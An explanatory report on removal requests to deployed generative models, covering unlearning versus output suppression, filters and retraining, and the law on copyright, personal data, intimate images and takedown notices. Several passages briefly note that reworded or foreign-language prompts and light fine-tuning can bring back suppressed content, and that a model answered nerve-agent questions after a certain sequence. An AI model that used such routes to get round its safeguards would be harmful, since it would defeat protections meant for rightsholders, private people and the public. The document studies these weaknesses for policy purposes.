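# Handling a stream of removal requests for deployed generative models

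## What a removal request asks for and where a model can be changed

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to an instruction, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train them on very large collections of material, much of it copied from the public internet, including song lyrics, family photographs, gossip about private people and information about chemistry. A model can reproduce some of this material when prompted. A removal request, or takedown request, is a demand to stop a deployed model from producing specified material or to remove what the model learned from it.

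Websites and search engines have handled similar requests for decades by deleting a file or removing a link. A model contains no such file, so its operator (the company that runs it) has to decide what would count as removal. It has to do this repeatedly on the same model, because requests keep arriving and a change made for one can interfere with the others.

### Four requests

In one hypothetical case, a songwriter finds that a chatbot prints the whole lyric of one of her songs when given the title. She wants the lyric removed from the model and would prefer that the company had never trained on it.

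A man with no criminal record asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he served four years in prison for fraud. This claim may well not appear in any document, because language models produce plausible wording that is sometimes false.

A woman learns that people are using an image generator to make sexual pictures with her face. She wants the pictures to stop and cares little about what the developer trained the model on.

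A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour reports that one of them gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent after a certain sequence of questions. The researcher has no particular document to cite, and rewording one answer would not help much.

The songwriter wants a record removed, the man wants a claim corrected, the woman wants an output suppressed, and the researcher wants the model to lose an ability. Much of the technical literature uses "unlearning" for all four, though in its strict sense the term means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. *Position*, by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), objects to the loose usage because readers can no longer tell whether a method removes the influence of some data or only changes the answers to some prompts. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du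 and colleagues (2026), likewise treats deleting a record, suppressing an answer and editing a fact as operations with different outcomes, each needing its own tests.

The requests are also vaguer than they look. The songwriter can name her song, but Jha and Allouah (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone like her cannot know which documents, quotations and near-copies in an enormous training collection support the model's ability to recite it. The researcher's request leaves unclear how much to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether an operator who receives a similar request about bomb-making should block only step-by-step weapon instructions or the surrounding chemistry as well. Inspecting the training data cannot answer that question, so somebody has to choose a policy.

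### Weights, training data and memorisation

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Large models have billions of them. To train a language model, a developer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words turned into numbers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This first stage, called pre-training, uses vast amounts of text. A second stage, fine-tuning, continues the adjustment on smaller and more selected material, such as conversations. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Image generators learn from pictures and captions, and the result is also a set of weights.

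It is hard to find the weights that hold the lyric and erase them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told Canadian regulators that each adjustment in training depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect of one document spreads through the weights and mixes with the effects of everything that follows (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). OpenAI also said that its models contain no index of which data changed which weight, according to the office's full report.

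Even so, models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between academic experts and data protection regulators, uses "memorisation" for the case where a model learns a particular training example exactly or almost exactly. It cites *New York Times* articles that appeared in ChatGPT's output, and work at Google DeepMind that extracted verbatim training text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the most common technical definition is extractable memorisation, which counts a text as memorised if some prompt gets the model to reproduce it. One successful prompt therefore proves that the songwriter's lyric is still in the model, but a hundred failed prompts don't prove that it has been removed, because another prompt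 might still work.

A model can also output information that no training document contains. In an example from Gray and Smith, one sentence places Lucy at John's house on Saturday and another places John's house in Washington, so together they place Lucy in Washington on Saturday. Gray and Smith call this latent information, as opposed to observable information, which appears explicitly in the data. An operator can, with some effort, search a data set for observable information, but can't do the same for latent information because it isn't written anywhere in the data.

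### Three places to act

An operator can act on the filters around the model, on the weights, or on the data for the next training run.

A filter is a separate program that checks a prompt before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. It may use a blocklist of names, texts or topics that must not appear. The developer can also change the model's weights, either through weight edits, which are small targeted changes, or through further fine-tuning. A third option is to change the data by leaving the material out when training a new model. The table compares these three approaches in relative terms.

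| Where the operator acts | Speed | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Fast: works once the operator updates the filter | Low per request, plus the running cost of checking traffic | Only services that run the filter; the weights stay the same, and clever prompts may get past |
| The weights | Slower: the operator has to compute the change, test it and release a new checkpoint | Usually well below full retraining; testing for side effects adds to it | Every service that uses the new checkpoint; other wordings may still bring the material out, and unrelated abilities may suffer |
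| Data for the next training run | Slowest: nothing changes until a new model replaces the old one | Very high for a run made only for removals; lower if a run was due anyway, though finding the material still costs money | Future models only; these may still produce something similar |

For the woman with the image generator, speed matters most, so a filter is the obvious first step. It will not help much if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model released this way cannot include system-level safeguards, so whoever runs a copy has to add their own. For the researcher's nerve agent, too, neither a filter on the official service nor a later edit to the developer's own weights would change copies already downloaded.

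Besides its model and filters, a modern chatbot may also search the web, consult a store of documents, or keep notes on earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues stress that the information targeted for removal can survive in any of these sources and reappear after the operator has changed the weights. If the false fraud story about the man came from a web page, and the chatbot looks up that page each time someone types his name, editing the weights does not remove the cause.

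### Removing data and suppressing outputs

The strict meaning of unlearning has a mathematical form, which Yoon and colleagues set out. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part that has to go, the forget set. The remainder, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can lead to many slightly different models. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of those possible models. A procedure that turns the old model into a new one, $\Theta'$, achieves exact deletion if

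$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)).$$

The resulting model must have the same distribution as one retrained without the forget set. Developers can rarely achieve this for large models, so most research uses an approximate version, in which a chosen measure of distance between the two distributions must stay below a tolerance $\tau$. The formula places no direct limit on what the model outputs, so a model can satisfy it exactly and still produce the content the requester complained about.

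Bogen and colleagues base their argument on the difference between targeted removal, which removes the influence of chosen training data, and targeted suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs. Operators may need either or both, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

A system can suppress content without removing it. If a filter catches the songwriter's lyric, the weights that produced it are unchanged, so the filter would probably not satisfy a law or contract that required the data's removal. The filter may even need its own copy of the lyric to recognise it. Changing the weights to discourage an answer can also leave the content recoverable. Yoon and colleagues collect studies in which paraphrased questions, questions in other languages or a little extra fine-tuning brought back supposedly forgotten content. They also describe a subtler case, in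 which a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning that it had no right to use and then has to make the model unlearn it. Blocking the original questions is very little evidence of unlearning if the model has kept the general skill it gained from them.

Removal without suppression is less intuitive, but Bogen and colleagues demonstrate it well with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse among them. When asked for Mickey Mouse, it still produces a recognisable likeness, apparently because the training set includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Their other examples are hypothetical but plausible. A model could generate a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It could also produce a sensitive guess about one patient's health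 from similar people's data, if a user supplies a few facts about the patient in the prompt.

The image case also applies to the woman's request. A generator that has learned faces and bodies in general does not need her photograph in its training data if the user can upload one. Retraining without her pictures might satisfy an objection to the use of her data but do almost nothing about the abuse. The nerve agent request is harder still, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model trained without that material.

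Removing more material can damage the model. In the paper's Spider-Man example, deleting every official picture would still leave pictures of Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would presumably remove Spider-Man, but it would also wreck the model.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of content than for others. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data can make similar outputs less likely, but deny that it can rule them out. The reduction should be large for a long, exact text, since a model is unlikely to produce forty lines of a particular lyric by recombining other songs. The practical difficulty for the songwriter is finding all the copies, the problem Jha and Allouah raise. Removal helps much less with a short string, a face, a cartoon character or a chemical method.

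### What operators are known to do

The most detailed public account of a developer's practice comes from the Canadian investigation. The federal privacy commissioner conducted it with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta and published the findings on May 6, 2026. The investigation examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which ran ChatGPT when the inquiry began and which OpenAI has since retired. The regulators did not assess later models, but they considered new measures that OpenAI described to them.

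OpenAI told the investigators that "untraining" a model so that it no longer uses or generates a particular person's information "is not currently feasible". Instead, when it grants a deletion request, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist and filters the information out of later training runs. Both steps require OpenAI to verify that the information belongs to the requester alone, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that this may often not be possible.

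The man with the invented prison term is on a blocklist, so ChatGPT no longer answers any questions about him. This suppresses true information as well as the false claim. OpenAI has since added more precise tools. It can block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available, and for corrections it can steer the model towards a web search for current information about the person. It has also begun to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its data before training on it.

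All this rests largely on what OpenAI told the regulators, but it matches what outside experts said at a July 2025 meeting. Gray and Smith report that the experts agreed that neither retraining for removal nor unlearning by changing the weights was in routine use, and that most developers relied on suppression filters. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* is also consistent with this account, since it describes a request to keep personal details out of ChatGPT's responses.

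Other developers disclose less. Anthropic says it has limited ability to find an individual's data in its training material, and that it considers complaints about the answers of its model Claude case by case. In a privacy policy, it promises reasonable efforts to correct false statements about a person, but warns that correction may not always be technically possible. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) invites objections and correction requests, and briefly mentions updating "model filters" and honouring removal requests from rights holders.

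No developer appears to have reported, since the Canadian findings, that it edits a deployed model's weights in response to individual requests. The closest report is in the findings themselves, which state that when OpenAI confirms that a statement about someone is inaccurate, it "may attempt to fine-tune the models" to correct it, and uses the blocklist if that proves impossible. OpenAI also trains its models to decline questions about private details such as home addresses. This training changes the weights for a whole class of questions at once, so it would not specifically help a man whom the model falsely describes as having served a prison sentence.

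## What the law requires of model operators

Two legal questions determine whether a blocklist is a sufficient answer to a removal request: whether the weights themselves contain the protected material, and whether a particular output infringes someone's right. If the weights count as a copy of the songwriter's lyric, the operator holds an unauthorised copy even when nobody asks for the song, and a filter is not enough. If they do not, the songwriter can still complain about the outputs, and a filter that reliably stops them may be all she can demand of the deployed model.

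She may also have a claim about the copying done during training. Verfassungsblog (2025), a website for legal scholarship, treats that as separate from whether the finished model is a copy. The distinction matters because a removal request usually arrives long after training ends.

### Copies in the weights

GEMA collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and on November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

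The court compared the original lyrics with the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o in response to simple prompts. This was enough to establish that the models had memorised the lyrics, according to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The court then held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction under German copyright law, because the work is physically fixed in the model and a prompt can retrieve it. The law firm CMS reports that the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights. On that reasoning, it would be little help in Munich for OpenAI to argue, as it did to the Canadian regulators, that its models contain no index of which data changed which weight.

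OpenAI had also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the court held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data but not the training itself. It also held that the operator is liable for the outputs because the operator controls the process that generates them. Responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who types a simple prompt.

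The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or to store them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A good filter would keep the lyrics out of the models' answers. To end the storage, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the weights or run the models from servers outside Germany. The tracker lists an appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court of Munich.

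Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope by applying it to incidental memorisation. This objection seems strongest for short phrases, which a model might produce without having kept any particular text. But a model that prints a whole lyric when given the title must hold the words in some recoverable form, so the dispute in that case is whether the law should call that form a copy.

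A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court had reached a different conclusion in a case about images. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its primary copyright claims at the end of the proceedings, so the court did not decide them. The remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which here meant importing an article that is an "infringing copy" into the UK or distributing one there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify, but only if it contained a copy. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the evidence showed the weights of Stable Diffusion never contained or stored Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts* quotes the judge's answer to whether a model becomes an infringing copy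 because its training exposed the weights to infringing copies: "In my judgment, it is not."

The rulings differ partly because the evidence differed. The Munich judges saw lyrics that the model had produced with little prompting, while the English judge found that the model stored no photographs. An English case in which the claimant could show a model reproducing a whole work would differ from the one already decided.

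The disagreement is still real, and the Munich court has since gone further. On July 31, 2026 it ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which loses some detail but still reproduces a recognisable work. They found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying six songs for training in the United States, by memorising them in the model in Germany, by offering the model to the public, and through its outputs. Suno faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach of the order, which LG München I (2026) sets out song by song. Both GEMA rulings come from the same court of first instance, so they are far from settled German law.

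Getty's case is also still open. The judge gave the agency permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win might change less than expected because only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings weights into the UK, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe, and Stability AI could avoid the ruling by offering only that version. The Munich order on storage leaves a similar gap, so an operator with a hosted model might well find it easier to move some servers abroad than to edit the model's weights.

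### When an output infringes

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, is mainly about outputs. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini reuses its articles. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and public objections to it. The article mentioned neither, according to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

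On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published an opinion on the case. EU law gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles, and Szpunar reads it as protecting how an article expresses the news but not the facts. The press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises the test. A chatbot may infringe the right if it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably fails this test.

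For removal requests, the more important question is when the operator is liable for such reuse. Szpunar would hold it liable if the reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter the reuse credibly and effectively. On that approach, a working filter could help the operator avoid liability. It would not protect a service whose business depends on replacing the articles, and a filter that users can easily get past would hardly count as effective.

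Gemini fetches such articles from the web while it answers, so the operator can stop using a site without changing the weights. The songwriter's lyric, however, comes out of the model itself. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court not to answer the Hungarian judges' questions about training, since nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's reading, but he warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

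### The American safe harbour

Copyright owners in the United States send takedown notices under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Congress wrote the best-known part of that section for companies that host users' files. A host avoids damages for a user's infringing upload if it removes the file "expeditiously" after a proper notice and meets other conditions, such as having a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days for the removal.

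The safe harbour for hosts covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A chatbot's answer doesn't plainly fit those words, because the user asks for something but the operator's model composes the answer, using weights the operator trained on data it chose. The notice procedure also fits badly. The copyright owner has to identify the infringing material and give enough information for the host to find it, but a songwriter can't give an address for a lyric in the weights. A related safe harbour for search engines covers links to infringing material on other sites, but a model that recites a song is not providing a link.

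An operator could reply that the user directs the output by writing the prompt. The argument is stronger when users save generated pictures to a public gallery on the operator's website, since the gallery is much like ordinary hosting. Even then, the model can still generate a picture again after the operator deletes it from the gallery.

An operator without the safe harbour is not automatically liable, because it can still use the defences in ordinary copyright law, including fair use. Verfassungsblog notes that two lower courts had accepted the fair use defence for AI training by July 2025. However, a host that follows the safe harbour procedure knows it is protected from damages, whereas a model operator could act promptly on every notice and still lose in court.

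### Personal data in a model

A man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted fraudster could use several rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The right to rectification fits his case best because it entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The right to erasure applies only on certain grounds, for instance that the operator no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully, and the operator can refuse where freedom of expression and information requires keeping the data.

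He could also object. Developers often rely on "legitimate interests", one of the legal bases in the GDPR, to train on personal data, and people can object to such processing for reasons arising from their own situation. The operator must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If it can't, the person may also demand erasure.

Whichever right a person uses, the operator must reply without undue delay, and within one month of receiving the request, to say what it has done. It can take up to two more months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must tell the person about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. It must also communicate any refusal within a month. An operator with thousands of requests may therefore have up to three months in total, but that is very little time if the only true remedy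 is to train a new model.

These duties apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, told them in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It rejected the view that such models always are. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

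A filter can make accidental disclosure through prompts much less likely, but it protects less against direct extraction. The Board also listed measures that could strengthen a developer's case for relying on legitimate interests, such as letting people report personal data that a model has memorised and how to reproduce it, so that the developer can assess whether unlearning would help. If a developer has trained on data unlawfully, a regulator may even order it to erase the data set or the model, if that is proportionate.

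Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper five months earlier. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, and that these do not identify anyone. On this view, storing the model does not count as processing personal data, so people cannot exercise their rights against the weights, only against the prompts and answers of the chatbot built on the model. If that is right, blocking an answer could be a complete remedy for the man, at least within the operator's deployed service.

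So privacy regulators have split over much the same question as the copyright courts. The Board's opinion is the better guide to what a European regulator is likely to do, since the Board represents all of them. But the opinion leaves open whether a blocklist counts as erasure when the weights do contain personal data.

If no training document contains the invented prison term, rectification would have to mean changing the system's output. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a similar complaint with Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. Noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop such errors, which is much more than blocking the man's name.

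Since January 2025, California's consumer privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A business has 45 days to answer a request for deletion or correction and can extend the deadline once by another 45. The statute doesn't settle whether a system with an effective filter is still "capable of outputting" the information. An operator could argue that it isn't, and a requester could answer that the model behind the filter still is.

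The deletion right is also narrower than the European one. It covers information that a business collected from the person requesting deletion, and the law excludes much publicly available information. That could leave out a good deal of what developers copy from the web. The man would do better to ask for a correction, since his complaint is that the information is wrong.

### Intimate images and dangerous instructions

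The woman whose face appears in generated sexual pictures has a much faster remedy in the United States, mainly against the websites that show them. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request if it was published without the consent of the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Act covers both photographs and realistic AI-generated images of identifiable people. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

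The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for her, must sign the request, identify the image, help the platform locate it, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. A request can therefore only concern an image that already exists.

The Act defines a covered platform as a public website, online service or app that primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, or that regularly publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. A company that only offers a model through a chat window or a programming interface doesn't obviously fit either description. A company that also runs a public gallery or a social network where users post what they generate might. An operator could argue that a private picture generator is not a forum, and it would have a good case on the ordinary meaning of the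 word. The woman could reply that a service whose business is sexual pictures of real people "makes available" such images.

Even a company that the Act clearly covers only has to take down the image and its known identical copies. The Act does not require the company to stop its model from producing a new picture with a different pose or background. She depends on the operator's own rules, other laws, or a privacy claim such as the ones above to prevent that.

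None of the laws described here gives the researcher a right to have the nerve agent instructions removed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a duty they owe to the public and answer for to the European Commission. An outside researcher can supply evidence of a danger, but doing so doesn't set a legal deadline for removing a particular answer.

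### The complaint channel in the EU code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They can show that they meet this requirement by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on copyright.

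Companies that signed the copyright chapter agree to name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders and their representatives, which would include a collecting society such as GEMA. They must handle complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time, which the code does not define in days. A company can set aside a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that repeats one from the same rightsholder it has already answered.

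The channel is narrower than a takedown system, because a complaint has to allege that the company broke a commitment in the chapter. The songwriter could not just ask for her lyric to be removed, but she could cite the commitment to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. A filter is a natural safeguard to use. The complaint would not give her a right to have the model retrained, and signing the code doesn't protect a company from a copyright claim like GEMA's.

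The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Duty | Who may ask | Deadline | Is blocking known to satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German copyright law, as the Munich court applies it | Rightsholder or collecting society | None fixed for a request; a court order sets the terms | No, if the weights contain a copy; appeal pending in the OpenAI case |
| English copyright law, after the Getty ruling | Rightsholder | None fixed for a request | Not decided for outputs; the High Court found no copy in the weights that would need removing, but Getty has appealed |
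| US notice and takedown | Copyright owner or agent | "Expeditiously" | Unclear: the safe harbour does not plainly cover a model's own outputs |
| GDPR rectification, erasure and objection | The person concerned | One month, plus up to two more for complex or numerous requests | Not settled; more plausible on Hamburg's view than on the Board's |
| California deletion and correction | California resident | 45 days, plus up to 45 more | Not settled |
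| Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them | 48 hours | No: a covered platform must remove the image itself, but need not change a model |
| EU code, copyright chapter | Rightsholder or representative | A reasonable time | Plausible for complaints about outputs; the code does not say so expressly |

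## Lessons from copyright notices and search delisting

Copyright owners have been sending removal notices to American websites since 1998, and Europeans have been asking search engines to delist results about themselves since 2014. Nobody has comparable experience with removal requests for generative models. The two older systems show how people and companies behave when requests arrive by the thousand, although some of their lessons depend on features that models lack.

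### From notice to restoration

Suppose a user posts the songwriter's lyric on a website. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the songwriter sends the site a signed notice. The notice must identify the song and the page, give her contact details, and state her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. She must also declare under penalty of perjury that she owns the rights or acts for the owner. On the usual reading, the penalty of perjury does not cover her claim that the page infringes.

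The site then removes the page and takes reasonable steps to tell the user who posted it. If the user does nothing, the page stays down. If he objects, he can send a counter-notice, in which he swears that he believes the removal was a mistake, gives his name and address, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site forwards the counter-notice to the songwriter. Unless she reports that she has gone to court, the site must restore the page between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it.

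Either side can owe damages and legal costs for a material false statement, but only if it was made "knowingly". In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a case over a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use was not fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. This makes the penalty hard to apply to a careless sender, let alone to a badly designed program.

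The procedure lets a host avoid judging the dispute. YouTube says it cannot determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a licence. But it does screen counter-notices for completeness and a clear explanation, and in the second half of 2023 it forwarded only about 21% of them to the claimant.

The DMCA procedure fits search engines less well. Its rules on notifying users and restoring material cover files that a host stores for a subscriber, and a website is not a subscriber of the search engine that links to it. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* invites publishers who think Bing has wrongly removed a link to contact the company through its tools for website owners. This is more a courtesy than a right, so some people affected by removals were in a weak position long before generative models.

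### Twenty-one billion links

Copyright owners had reported 21.3 billion web addresses (URLs) to Google Search by November 28, 2026, according to Van der Sar's calculation from Google's bulk data in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. The total includes repeat requests for the same URL. From May to September 2026, copyright owners reported around 550 million URLs a month.

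Software writes these notices. The 3.4 billion URLs added since early May came in 11.9 million requests, an average of nearly 300 links each. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Link-Busters, which works for large book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the roughly five billion URLs reported in 2025. In late September 2026, Link-Busters was reporting almost exactly 10 million URLs a day. From October 2 to October 6, it reported fewer than 25,000 a day, for reasons nobody outside the company seems to know, and Google's monthly total fell by more than a quarter.

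Google removed about 54% of the URLs reported to it in 2025. Another 35% were not in its search index, 8% were repeats, and it took no action on about 3%. Bing accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million URLs reported to it in the first half of 2026, but Microsoft's count excludes requests that failed a preliminary review. Neither company could have examined more than a small fraction of these pages by hand.

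### False and doubtful notices

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, the best-known study of notice quality, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that companies, mainly Google, had sent to Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, over six months in 2013. Reviewers compared 1,826 of the requests by hand with the material they targeted. In 4.2%, the material clearly did not match the work that the sender named. Another 28.4% were of doubtful validity for other reasons, such as possible fair use or missing information. A doubtful notice can still be justified, so the 28.4% is not an error rate.

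The researchers also examined notices sent to Google's image search, more of which come from individuals and small businesses. About 70% of these notices were doubtful, but one person had sent more than half of the sample. Excluding that person's notices, over a third were still doubtful. In a third part of the project, service providers said that they removed material even when they doubted a notice because they feared liability, and that counter-notices were rare.

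The 2013 figures are too old to describe today's traffic. Most of it now comes from a few companies that target pirate libraries, and TorrentFreak considers Link-Busters fairly accurate because it does little besides this work. A low average error rate would not help the victim of a deliberate false notice, however. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (April 2026) described how a false notice got Google to briefly delist a news story about a firm that sells search-engine marketing. Southern (2026) also warns in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* that a complaint can remove a live page before anyone resolves the dispute.

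In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests made through its public web form, which is open to anyone, to be likely false claims of ownership. That rate was more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools, which it offers to fewer people. YouTube says false claims usually come from people who impersonate a rightsholder, attack a competitor, try to remove criticism, or backdate their own work to pose as the original creator.

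YouTube caught these attempts, but it missed one in October 2026, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media. A company that fills YouTube channels with AI-generated videos claimed the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed her video, penalized her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

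### Matching without notices

A system called Content ID makes most copyright claims on YouTube automatically, without anyone sending a notice about a particular video. The rightsholder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording, and Content ID compares uploads with it. When it finds a match, it takes the action the rightsholder chose in advance, which may be to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or only track its viewing figures.

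Content ID produced 2.5 billion claims in 2025, over 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rightsholders used it, and they chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of cases.

An uploader who disagrees can file a dispute, which goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or uphold the claim. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release the claim or send a formal removal request. The uploader can still answer a removal request with a counter-notice under the DMCA. In 2025 uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51% of claims, and won 67% of those disputes.

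YouTube takes the low dispute rate as a sign that Content ID makes few errors, a conclusion that the digital rights group EFF calls laughable. The published numbers can't settle this. Let $s$ be the share of all claims that uploaders dispute and win, and let $p$ be the chance that the target of a wrong claim disputes it and wins. If uploaders only ever win against wrong claims, the error rate is

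$$e = \frac{s}{p}.$$

The 2025 figures put $s$ at about 0.35%. The error rate would be 0.35% if every uploader who received a wrong claim disputed it and won, 3.5% if one in ten did, and 35% if one in a hundred did. YouTube does not publish $p$ and would struggle to measure it.

$p$ is probably well below one. A hobbyist who loses a few cents of advertising revenue has little reason to spend an evening on a dispute. Others fear that disputing a claim will make things worse. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed people who make videos and other posts for a living, and found that fear of penalties and trouble using the appeal process led most of them to censor or adjust their work before posting it. None of this appears in dispute counts. However, an uploader also wins when the claimant lets the 30 days pass without responding, so some of the claims that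 uploaders defeated may have been correct.

A better way to measure errors is to upload videos whose status is known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, did this with several thousand private uploads. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have caught. These rates can't be applied to the 2.5 billion real claims, which come from a very different mix of videos, but they show that a system with hardly any disputes can make many mistakes. The researchers attribute the errors mostly to YouTube's rules about who may submit reference files, and less to the matching technology.

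One bad reference file can cause many wrong claims. YouTube describes how a news channel submitted NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA. A model operator's blocklist has the same weakness, because one mistaken entry changes the answers for every user.

### Delisting after Google Spain

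The European delisting system began with a Spanish man who objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union left the newspaper's page alone but held that Google might have to stop linking to it in searches for his name. Under Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the test is whether the links are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". Google must weigh this against the public's interest in finding the page, which is stronger if the person has a role in public life.

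Google's staff make the first decision on delisting requests case by case, taking about six days on average, according to Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*. If Google refuses, the requester can complain to a privacy regulator or go to court.

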